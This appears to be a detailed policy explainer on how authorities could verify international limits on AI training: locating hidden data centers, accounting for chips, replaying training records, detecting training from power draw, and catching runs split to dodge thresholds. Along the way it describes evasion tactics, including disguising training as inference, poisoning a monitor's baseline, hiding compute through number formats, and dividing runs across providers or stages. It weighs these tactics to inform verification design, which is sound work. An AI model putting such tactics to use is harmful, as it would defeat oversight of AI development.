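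Aircraft and drones can photograph details a few centimeters across, but only on the outside of a building, and a government can refuse to let them fly over. Sensors on the ground can pick up the noise and vibration of cooling equipment, even from an underground site. They have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion about a particular place but aren't practical for searching a whole country.

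Electricity records can also help reveal a data center, if the utility cooperates. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center's use hardly changes. However, smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power day and night. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each.

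An AI data center's electricity use can therefore look like that of a lawful mine. The two are also becoming harder to separate as businesses. Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing. A ban on AI training would leave mining lawful, so mines could still mask hidden data centers. The authority would have to register large mines as well, or at least visit them.

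How practical such visits are depends on the number of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. The same researchers estimated 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If 50 teams each visited one site a week, they could visit 1,325 sites in about six months, but 30,000 would take more than 11 years. Even the larger estimate includes only known data centers, and a 0.1-megawatt cluster could go unnoticed among the millions of commercial electricity customers in the United States alone.

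### How many chips are accounted for

An authority can also look for data centers by tracing where the chips went. Epoch AI has done this with permits, company documents and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the data centers Epoch AI has located hold about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 15%. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, mostly in public sources, so a government with access to customs and utility records should be able to locate many more.

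Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million chips to their owners and attributes about 1.1 million more to China without naming a company. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. If each chip is about as powerful as an H100, a million would also be enough for 100 hidden clusters of 10,000 chips each.

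Purchase records show who bought a chip, but not necessarily who has it now or where it is. Some buyers resell chips, including to smugglers who supply China. When the buyer still owns the chips, the authority can compare purchases with declarations. If a company bought 60,000 chips but declares data centers that hold 50,000, it has to explain the difference.

Some of the missing chips may have broken or been scrapped, so the authority would have to allow for losses, much as nuclear inspectors allow for measurement error in a large plutonium plant. If 1% of the 15.7 million traced chips were unaccounted for, that would be 157,000 chips, enough for a very large cluster. Inspectors could reduce this allowance by asking to see broken chips before owners discard them.

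Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the authority could track every new chip from the factory, it would need to search for hidden chips only when the rule took effect, not every year, because no new ones could reach undeclared sites. The hidden stock would also shrink as chips failed, but it could still become more dangerous if training came to need less computation. If, over a year, a tenth of the hidden chips failed and the computation needed to train a given model fell to a third, the remaining chips could train 2.7 times as many such models a year as before.

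### What changes when the owner hides the site

The detection limits so far assume that owners make no effort to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could not completely rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. An owner can make a building less conspicuous or keep it out of some records. For example, a site that generates its own electricity does not appear among a utility's large customers.

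Hiding from several kinds of search is harder than hiding from one. Suppose that satellite images, purchase records and tips from staff each have a 30% chance of exposing a site. If the three methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%. A careful owner would try to suppress all three, so the methods would not be fully independent and the real figure would be lower. Even a 30% chance would deter the risk-neutral company in the earlier example, whose break-even probability was 25%.

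Koopmanschap and Barten say that their estimate of what is possible with concealment is very uncertain, and acknowledge that the 10,000-chip limit relies on a single open study. That study shows that sites of that size can be detected, but smaller ones may also be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

The analysis covers specialized AI chips but not the graphics cards in ordinary computers. It is also purely technical, and does not address whether a country would open its utility records to foreigners, how rivals would check each other's searches, or what would happen after a discovery. In the whaling and test-ban cases, those political questions caused at least as much trouble as the instruments did.

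### How much training a hidden site could do

The compute threshold determines how large a site an authority has to find. Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful floating-point operations (FLOP) a second during training, about 40% of its rated speed. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, and a cluster of 1,000 would reach 10^24 in the same time.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
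|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

By this calculation, a site with 10,000 chips would take about four years to match the Grok 4 run. A hidden developer at such a site could not keep up with today's largest lawful runs but could easily break a lower limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare treaty proposals that would ban runs above thresholds between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 289 days even on 100,000 chips, so an authority enforcing that threshold can concentrate on very large sites. If the threshold is 10^24, a cluster of 1,000 chips can complete a forbidden run in a month, and satellites would probably not find a cluster that small.

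Better training methods make the authority's task harder even if the threshold stays the same. In the earlier example, a model that took 10,000 chips to train needed only about 1,000 two years later. Someone could then train it at a site too small for satellites to detect, in a run that falls below the threshold.

The authority also needs to act quickly, because a month-long run would end long before an investigation as slow as those into CFC-11 or Megaspeed. Construction gives some extra warning at large sites, since building a 10-megawatt data center takes much longer than doing one run in it. A small cluster may fit in an existing building and so give no such warning.

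The new American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies, about 750 H100s, already applies to sites that satellites would probably miss.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People who work on a hidden project may reveal it even if the building looks ordinary. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "layers" of verification for computing that uses thousands of chips over several months. Three rely on security features in the chips or on devices attached to them, and much of that technology does not exist yet. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images as a useful supplement but less robust than any of the six.

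Whistleblower programs are reportedly almost ready to use, but their results depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If only 10 people know, the chance falls to 10%. If 200 people know but are more loyal or more frightened, so that each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the chance is 18%.

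Insiders have exposed some violations and kept others secret for years. Whole crews knew about the Soviet Union's illegal whaling, yet it stayed secret for decades. In Iraq, an engineer's defection helped expose the country's enrichment program. Volkswagen fitted 11 million cars with hidden devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), American regulators learned about the devices in August 2015, when an employee defied his supervisors and told them.

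Rewards might persuade more people to talk. The SEC, the American financial regulator, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). At those rates, an informant would receive between $400 million and $1.2 billion of the $4 billion penalty in the earlier example. But a foreign government that runs a secret project will not pay a fine, so the reward would need another source of money. Scher, who works at MIRI, also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

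Whistleblowers are probably more useful under a ban than under a licensing system. If nobody may train a model above the threshold, any engineer asked to work on such a run knows it is illegal. Under licensing, the engineer may assume the company has a license. A public register of licensed runs would let staff check, though companies might object to revealing their plans.

Scher's catalog contains 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on AI research, eight of them aimed at covert projects. One is to interview researchers, who number perhaps in the tens of thousands worldwide. Inspectors could compare their accounts and ask why a specialist had left a well-known laboratory for an unknown employer. Baker and colleagues warn that interviews work only if the people involved cannot lie convincingly. Polygraph tests may not help much because, although the CIA requires its staff to take them, scientists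 have not established that they are reliable for screening.

Intelligence agencies can look for unusual hiring, payments and chip rentals without asking another country's permission. Officials can also run sting operations to catch chip owners willing to rent to a forbidden project. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with some of the methods each used to monitor the other's weapons. An AI treaty could include a similar promise.

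Secret evidence is hard to share, and other countries may not believe it. The United States had this problem when it accused China over its nuclear test site, even though others had access to the seismic record. Intelligence agencies can also misunderstand what they see, as they did in Iraq. Scher thinks AI projects are harder to find than weapons programs were, because chips and data centers are the only inputs that leave much physical trace.

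A tip or an intelligence report usually can't prove a violation without an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No member has used this power. Governments may be reluctant to accuse one another openly, as Norway was when it suspected the Soviet whalers. An AI authority that needed a government's request for each search might receive few requests for the same reason.

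These methods would also become less effective if AI systems did more of the work. A project that now needs hundreds of specialists might need only a few people to look after the chips, so fewer people could report it. Scher calls secret data centers the hardest problem in verification, partly for this reason. He also cites evidence that researchers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models. He knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. Eight chips would need about ten years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so small clusters matter more for a ban on research than for a limit on training.

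### How serious a worry are hidden runs?

*Certified Safe* proposes that the US government approve frontier AI models roughly as it approves aircraft. It ranks secret training as "perhaps the least concerning" of the obvious ways companies might evade the rules. It classes the problem as "shallow", meaning regulators can readily solve it, and treats the possibility that a company might use an unapproved model internally as a greater concern.

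Only a few data centers can train a frontier model, and their operators had to report them to the government. Cloud companies could check who their customers were, which would make it harder to divide a run between providers. The regulator could also audit large data centers at random.

The reporting duty lapsed with Executive Order 14110. Even while in force, it covered only clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at their rated speed for training. The operator of a site with 10,000 would not have had to report it. Audits and customer checks also work only at data centers the regulator already knows about.

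The argument that very large training runs are hard to hide is stronger, and Koopmanschap and Barten largely agree with it. The two sources differ mainly because they address different rules. *Certified Safe* considers companies in one country that want to train frontier models, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten consider an international agreement whose threshold may keep falling. *Certified Safe* itself classes the decay of compute thresholds as a "deep" problem that needs much more work.

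The 2024 assessment still seems reasonable for a limit of 10^26 FLOP that applies to American companies. A company with 10,000 hidden chips would have to keep a site worth about $400 million secret for most of a year to complete one run of that size. The assessment is much too optimistic for an international limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a thousand chips could finish the run in a month and the authority would probably learn of it only if someone involved talked or purchase records identified the owner.

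## Checking what a licensed data center is running

An authority that knew about every data center would still have to find out what the chips inside were doing. This is true even under a ban on large training runs, because as long as the chips stay on, lawful inference, which means running existing models for customers, can hide unlawful training. For example, a company could train at night on the same chips that serve customers during the day.

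### Accounting for chip-hours

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an approach called compute accounting. A company keeps a register of what each chip did and when. Inspectors verify enough of the register to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

For example, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors verify 95% of them, 360,000 remain unverified. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the company could do about 5 × 10^23 FLOP with those hours. This is below a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, but a run that continued for two months would pass it. At a site with 100,000 chips, an unverified 5% would be enough for five runs of 10^24 FLOP in a month. Inspectors therefore have to verify a larger share of the work at larger sites, and a larger share everywhere if the threshold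 falls.

### Snapshots and training records

The best-known scheme for checking a training run comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* It has five steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly pauses the chip and copies the model parameters in its memory. It also computes a hash, a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed the copy. The owner stores the copy, but the firmware keeps the hash where the owner cannot alter it.
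2. The company keeps a record of each training run, including the data in order, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the company produces the matching copy and the record of the run that led to it.
5. Inspectors test whether the record is genuine. If it is, they can see how much computation the run used, what data went into it and what the model can do.

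If the snapshots came at fixed times, the owner could swap in harmless parameters just beforehand. Inspectors don't need to examine every chip, because a large run uses many chips and one incriminating snapshot is enough. The table gives Shavit's estimates for an owner of 100,000 H100s, assuming one snapshot per chip every ten days and a 90% chance of catching a violation within 30 days of its end.

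| Size of run | Chips to inspect each year |
|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP (PaLM, a Google model) | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 |

A snapshot proves a violation only if the chip took it after the run had passed the limit, so these figures apply to runs that continue to twice the listed size. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors would be enough to catch runs of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. By the same calculation, enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP would take more than 2,000 inspectors.

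The fifth step is the weakest, because a company may be able to invent a false record that leads to the same parameters. Researchers have already fooled an earlier method for verifying such records, which was designed to catch cheaters who had not done the original training. A company forging its own record has the true one to work from, and may be willing to spend more computation on the forgery than on the training run. Shavit suggests making companies commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they cannot know which parameters the chip will record. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret. But Shavit left designing a secure method as an open problem, and two years later Baker and colleagues still listed detecting such forgeries among the main research challenges.

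The scheme also needs secure firmware, which many chips already in use lack. Some chips would be exempt because they do other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish that work from training.

### Re-running a sample of the work

To test a training record, inspectors start from one saved version of the model, repeat the training on the next batches of recorded data, and compare the result with the next saved version. They can do this for a random sample of segments. Suppose 1% of a run's segments are unlawful, perhaps because the company used forbidden data. If inspectors re-run n segments, the chance that they catch at least one unlawful segment is:

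1 − 0.99^n

If 1% of a training run's segments are unlawful, inspectors who re-run 100 segments chosen at random have a 63% chance of catching at least one unlawful segment. Re-running 299 raises the chance to 95%. In a long run, the number they need to re-run barely depends on the total number of segments, so for a run of 100,000 segments they repeat only 0.3% of the computation. If only 0.1% of the segments are unlawful, they need to re-run 2,995 for the same 95% chance. These figures assume that inspectors recognize every unlawful segment they re-run. If they recognize only half, they need 598 segments instead of 299.

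False segments are hard to recognize because even honest repetitions do not match exactly. Computers round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and these differences build up during training. *OVIG* (2026) concludes that exact replay is hard to deploy in training systems built for speed. It instead compares gradients, the adjustments calculated at each training step, and accepts differences within a range measured in experiments. A cheater could try to keep false results within that range. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reduces the computation needed for checking by recording the values that pass between blocks of a model's layers, so that a checker can recompute a single block inside a secure part of a processor.

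Re-running works better for inference. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even with settings meant to remove randomness. In the paper's own method, the company and the checker use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. More than 98% of tokens, the pieces of words a model produces, then match exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguishes the declared model from a version with its parameters compressed to four bits each. A company could use such a version to serve customers with less computing and train on the chips it freed. The software is public and already works with openly published models.

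Re-running requires access to the model and its data, which companies regard as trade secrets. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The company would first hand over only hashes of its records, then load the real records into the cluster, which would report only whether they passed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends simple code for this kind of server and suggests that independent teams could run several. Two rival governments may still find it hard to agree on a computer that neither could have tampered with. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for a trusted computer, but Karvonen and colleagues report that a leading method takes about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a small model.

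Sampling covers only work that appears in the company's records. A company that trains secretly will leave the run out of them, so every segment that inspectors re-run will be genuine. Inspectors can notice the omission only if they have an independent measure of what the chips did.

### Power measurements

In 2026 several groups tested whether training can be recognized from the electricity that chips use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. These readings are useful only if the owner cannot falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around a chip's power cables. They recognized training mainly by the update to the model's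 parameters at the end of each step, which does not happen during inference.

Both groups taught their software to recognize examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a single meter for a whole facility. During most large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and a quieter phase in which they exchange results, so the facility's power use rises and falls regularly.

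| Test | Tested on | Result without disguise | Result for the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | One H200 | At least 99.9% detected | At least 99.9% detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center | At least 96% detected | 27% detected in five minutes, 87% in a day |

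The hardest disguise for the first two groups to detect mixed inference with small updates to a few added parameters. Disguises also make training less efficient. Those that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a one-month run would take between 1.4 and 3.3 months. In the facility simulation, the only disguise that worked was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically. Small-scale experiments suggested that a developer would then need 93% to 267% more computation to get an equally good model.

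These results are promising, but none of these studies tested a real data center with thousands of chips. False alarms could be a serious problem at that scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, which is very uncertain because it rests on a single alarm, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, which a large training run would produce.

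The owner can also corrupt Kimpson's method at the start by secretly training while inspectors record the permitted work. In one experiment, Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level. The monitor then missed all the training in one disguised run and raised no alarm on permitted work. It still caught more than 99% of ordinary, undisguised training, so testing it with such training would not have exposed the fault.

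Estimating the amount of computation from power use is much harder. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the energy an Nvidia A100 used per operation varied 25-fold, depending mostly on the format of the numbers. A company can therefore do its declared work with less energy than inspectors expect and use the rest for hidden work. Even when inspectors knew the declared number format, the researchers could hide work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity, and they could not rule out hiding as much as 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a simpler format that the chip processes faster.

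Re-running the declared work and making further assumptions about the hidden work reduced the upper limit on hidden work to 5.9%. But inspectors would also need to know the chip's clock speed, and no method for reading it independently is ready to use. If the same limit held for a site with 100,000 chips, which the researchers have not shown, the company could hide the work of 5,900 chips and reach 10^25 FLOP in about seven weeks.

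Power readings contain no code, parameters or customer data. They may still reveal something about a model, since Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered a model's architecture from physical signals. A facility meter probably reveals less than a probe that takes ten million readings a second.

### Network traffic, cameras and inspectors

Inspectors could also monitor the data that enters and leaves a building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records hashes of all this traffic, which do not reveal the text. A separate cluster could later replay the customers' requests and confirm the answers. The device would not prevent a hidden run inside the building, but it would make it harder to get the finished model out unnoticed. Additional devices on the cables between chips could capture data from the computation itself,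 but this would put trade secrets at greater risk.

Another approach is to restrict the connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. Chips answering customers only need to send text out of the group, but chips training one model together have to exchange far more data. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the code, and the method would need only minor changes to existing technology. A group of 128 chips could still train a model alone, but at the speed assumed earlier it would take more than seven months to reach 10^24 FLOP.

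Inspectors with cameras could start work almost immediately. They can count the chips, confirm serial numbers and make sure that nobody takes chips to an undeclared site. This reveals the size and layout of a data center, but not what its chips are computing or anything about its models, so inspectors would also need other checks. Companies that don't want inspectors inside could remove the storage drives from selected servers and send the servers to a neutral site for inspection.

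### Chips that need a license to run

Chips could also be built to block unlicensed work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that controls everything going in and out. Before starting a computation above some threshold, the second processor would check for a valid license, a digital file that only the authority could sign, and would not start the computation if the license had expired. It could also require new firmware every three months and block the chip if the owner did not install it. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and might permanently disable the chip.

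The processors in many chips could combine their records and certify, for example, that a company had trained a model with less than 10^25 FLOP, without disclosing the exact amount or the model's design. In principle, this protects trade secrets better than re-running. It also gives whoever issues the licenses the power to switch off another country's computing. Petrie and colleagues suggest that changes to the rules could require approval from several governments.

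The cases would have to resist governments that physically possess the chips and have years to work on them. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In November 2026, however, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that even tamper-resistant monitoring firmware did not yet exist. Baker and colleagues expect that owners will be able to get around both built-in and external devices until much more research and testing is done.

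### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Much of the training described so far uses data that the company has before it starts, but in reinforcement learning, a model generates much of its own data. It attempts a task, such as a programming problem, many times. A program scores the attempts, and the training system adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The improved model then tries again.

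The chips are doing inference while the model makes its attempts, so a company could generate the attempts at a data center declared as serving customers and adjust the model's parameters at a smaller site elsewhere. Power measurements at the first site would correctly indicate inference, and inspectors who re-ran the answers would find them genuine. To detect the training, inspectors would have to find out who had received the answers and why.

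The authority must also decide which operations count toward the threshold. Suppose a run uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and four-fifths of that goes into generating attempts. If the authority counts only the operations that adjust the parameters, the total is 10^25 FLOP. If it counts all inference that might later help train a model, the total could include ordinary use by customers, because companies can train on their customers' conversations.

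Shavit's scheme is harder to apply here because a company cannot commit in advance to data that the model has not yet produced, so inspectors lose one of their defenses against false records. The snapshots would still help, because a model's parameters stay fixed during inference. If a site's snapshots show a slightly different model every few hours, the site is probably taking part in training. A company might explain the changes as frequent updates for customers, but it would then have to show where the updates came from.

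### What inspectors must establish under each rule

| Question | License | Ban on training above a threshold | Shutdown of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are all the declared chips still there? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are the chips training or serving customers? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How much computation has each run used? | Yes | Yes, if smaller runs are lawful | No |
| Do the data, methods and safety tests meet the conditions? | Yes | No | No |

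Inspectors have the most to establish under a license. Shavit points out that a harmful run and a beneficial one use the same hardware and may differ only in code and data. Power measurements are therefore little help at a site licensed to train. They may confirm that training is taking place, but inspectors need the training record to find out whether it is the licensed run. Inspectors also have to check that the company is not using the remaining chips for a second run.

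If training is banned but inference is allowed, signs of training at a data center that claims only to serve customers are much stronger evidence of a violation than they would be if training were licensed. Inspectors also need less access to trade secrets, because they don't have to judge how the company trained. The evidence is weaker if small runs remain lawful, since a company can describe part of a large run as routine fine-tuning. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, so a company could also pass that part off as serving customers.

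If the chips must be off, any computation is a violation, and inspectors don't need to know its purpose. They can disconnect the power, seal the servers and watch them with cameras. Disconnecting is safer than leaving chips idle, because an idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts in Kimpson and colleagues' tests, and that variation could hide a small amount of computation. Inspectors can verify a shutdown without learning anything about a company's models, but it ends every lawful use of the chips. The authority would still have to guard the chips, since an owner who moved them to an undeclared site could start training again.

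## Dividing a training run to stay below the threshold

Inspectors may know exactly what a data center is computing and still miss a large training run if the data center is doing only part of it. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare dividing a run in this way to splitting bank deposits. American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, so a customer with $27,000 might make three deposits of $9,000 to avoid the report. Doing so is a crime, even if the customer earned the money lawfully.

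Legislators who set a compute threshold have to decide what counts as one training run. Limits on building size raise a similar problem. Microsoft's data center in the Netherlands reportedly consists of three towers, each below the size limit. Whether such a site complies depends on whether officials measure the towers separately or together.

### Four ways to divide a run

A developer can divide a run among distant sites, cloud providers, legal owners or stages. Each kind of division defeats a different rule.

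| Division among | Rule it defeats | Rule that still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Distant sites | Limit on the size of a cluster or data center | Limit on the total FLOP of a run |
| Cloud providers | Separate reports by each provider | Reports that one authority adds up |
| Legal owners | Quota or license limit for each company | Limit on each model, whoever trains it |
| Stages | Limit on each run | Limit on all the computation behind a model |

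Companies already divide runs among distant sites for lawful reasons. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. It predicts that this will become more common because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt run could use a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers, though it predicts that developers will build larger single sites first. An authority therefore cannot treat heavy data traffic between two sites as proof of evasion.

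A customer could divide a training run among five cloud providers by renting 2,000 H100s from each for 100 days. At the useful speed assumed earlier, each provider would supply about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below a threshold of 10^25, but the total would be 3.5 × 10^25. A yearly allowance for each company would not prevent this either if five companies each rented one of the clusters in its own name.

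Developers can split a training run into stages inside a single registered building. One company might pre-train a model and pass it to another for more training, or a developer might train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Seferis and Fist consider a sequence of smaller runs the simplest option for a violator, because the technical work stays almost the same.

### Why training needed tightly linked chips

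In the usual method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different data. Each group calculates an adjustment to the parameters, and the groups combine their adjustments before the next step. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that the chips have to exchange updates several times a second.

Each update is large because it contains an adjustment for every parameter. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Over a typical home internet connection, one exchange of updates would take about eight days. The run needed about 235,000 exchanges, so it would have lasted about 5,000 years.

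In 2023 researchers published a method called DiLoCo, which exchanges updates much less often. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone on its own data, for up to 500 steps.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved from the starting point.
4. The sites combine these changes into a new shared model and begin again.

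Sites that exchange updates every 500 steps instead of every step send about 500 times less data. In the original experiments, this reduced the model's quality only slightly. Later methods also round the changes to the model's weights to fewer digits and send only the largest ones, saving the rest for a later exchange.

Reinforcement learning is even easier to divide, because the machines that generate attempts do not need to exchange updates with one another and can use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines or groups of machines to train its INTELLECT-2 model this way. Generating attempts took four times as much computation as adjusting the parameters.

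### The largest runs over the internet

The table compares xAI's Grok 4, which took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, with three of the largest runs that exchanged updates over the internet. The figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B use a standard approximation of six operations per parameter for each token of training data.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Computation | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
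| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | about 8,000 times as much |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | about 1,700 times as much |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | about 1,000 times as much |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these runs. Anyone with suitable chips could join without permission, and at least 70 participants did. Up to 20 contributed at a time, typically with eight Nvidia B200 chips each. They trained separately for 20 minutes, then took about 70 seconds to exchange results, so the chips were training about 94% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1.

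Covenant-72B was roughly as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it in the ordinary way on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, and better training data may account for some of the result. Still, the result weakens the earlier view that models trained this way would always be poor for their size.

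Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the computation used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would match frontier runs in about five and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect them to catch up this decade, mainly because their organizers would struggle to gather enough chips.

Epoch AI concludes from two precedents that decentralized networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI site capable of a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

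For a government enforcing a fixed threshold, the distance to the threshold matters more than the distance to the frontier. If runs keep growing 20-fold a year, they would go from Covenant-72B's size to 10^25 FLOP in about a year. This extrapolation is shaky because it relies on a few small projects, and Covenant-72B was no larger than the biggest runs Epoch AI had already counted in December.

Networks like these recruit in public, so an authority would easily notice them, but stopping them could be harder. New participants replace those who leave, and Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully decentralized network might have no operator that the authority could order to shut it down.

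A government that wanted to train in secret would more likely divide the run among a few of its own sites. It would not need volunteers, so Epoch AI's doubts about gathering chips apply less to it. It could also use better connections than the public internet.

### What still holds divided runs back

Bandwidth remains a constraint because larger models have more changes to send. Epoch AI thinks developers can combine existing methods to train much larger models over the internet, but many of those combinations are untested at scale.

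Most small machines don't have enough memory to take part in a DiLoCo run, because every participant has to hold the whole model and the working data for training it. This is why Covenant-72B's participants each needed at least eight data-center chips. Developers can instead split the model among machines, but the machines then have to exchange intermediate results throughout the run. The company Pluralis has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, and one with 7.5 billion on a volunteer network.

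Participants can also drop out or submit bad work. The Covenant-72B project had about 24 active participants on average and used the work of 17. Its organizers had to lengthen the training schedule when fewer people took part than planned. They also ran a program that tested whether contributions improved the model, since a stranger could otherwise copy someone else's work. Epoch AI thinks developers can solve these engineering problems.

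The efficiency lost by dividing a run may be the most useful limit for a regulator. Going from one site to eight has the same effect on quality as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend, Epoch AI calculates that a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as an ordinary run to get the same result. A violator would have to obtain more chips and electricity. If the authority counts every operation, a divided run would also have produced a weaker model by the time it reached the threshold.

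### Counting all the computation behind a model

The European Union's AI Act applies to models, so a developer cannot avoid its thresholds just by dividing a run into stages. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the Commission, test the model and protect it against theft.

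Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers have to add up the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The guidelines are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

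The guidelines also cover distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the smaller model's total includes the computation that went into the original. For example, if the original took 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the distillation 5 × 10^23, the smaller model's total is 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP.

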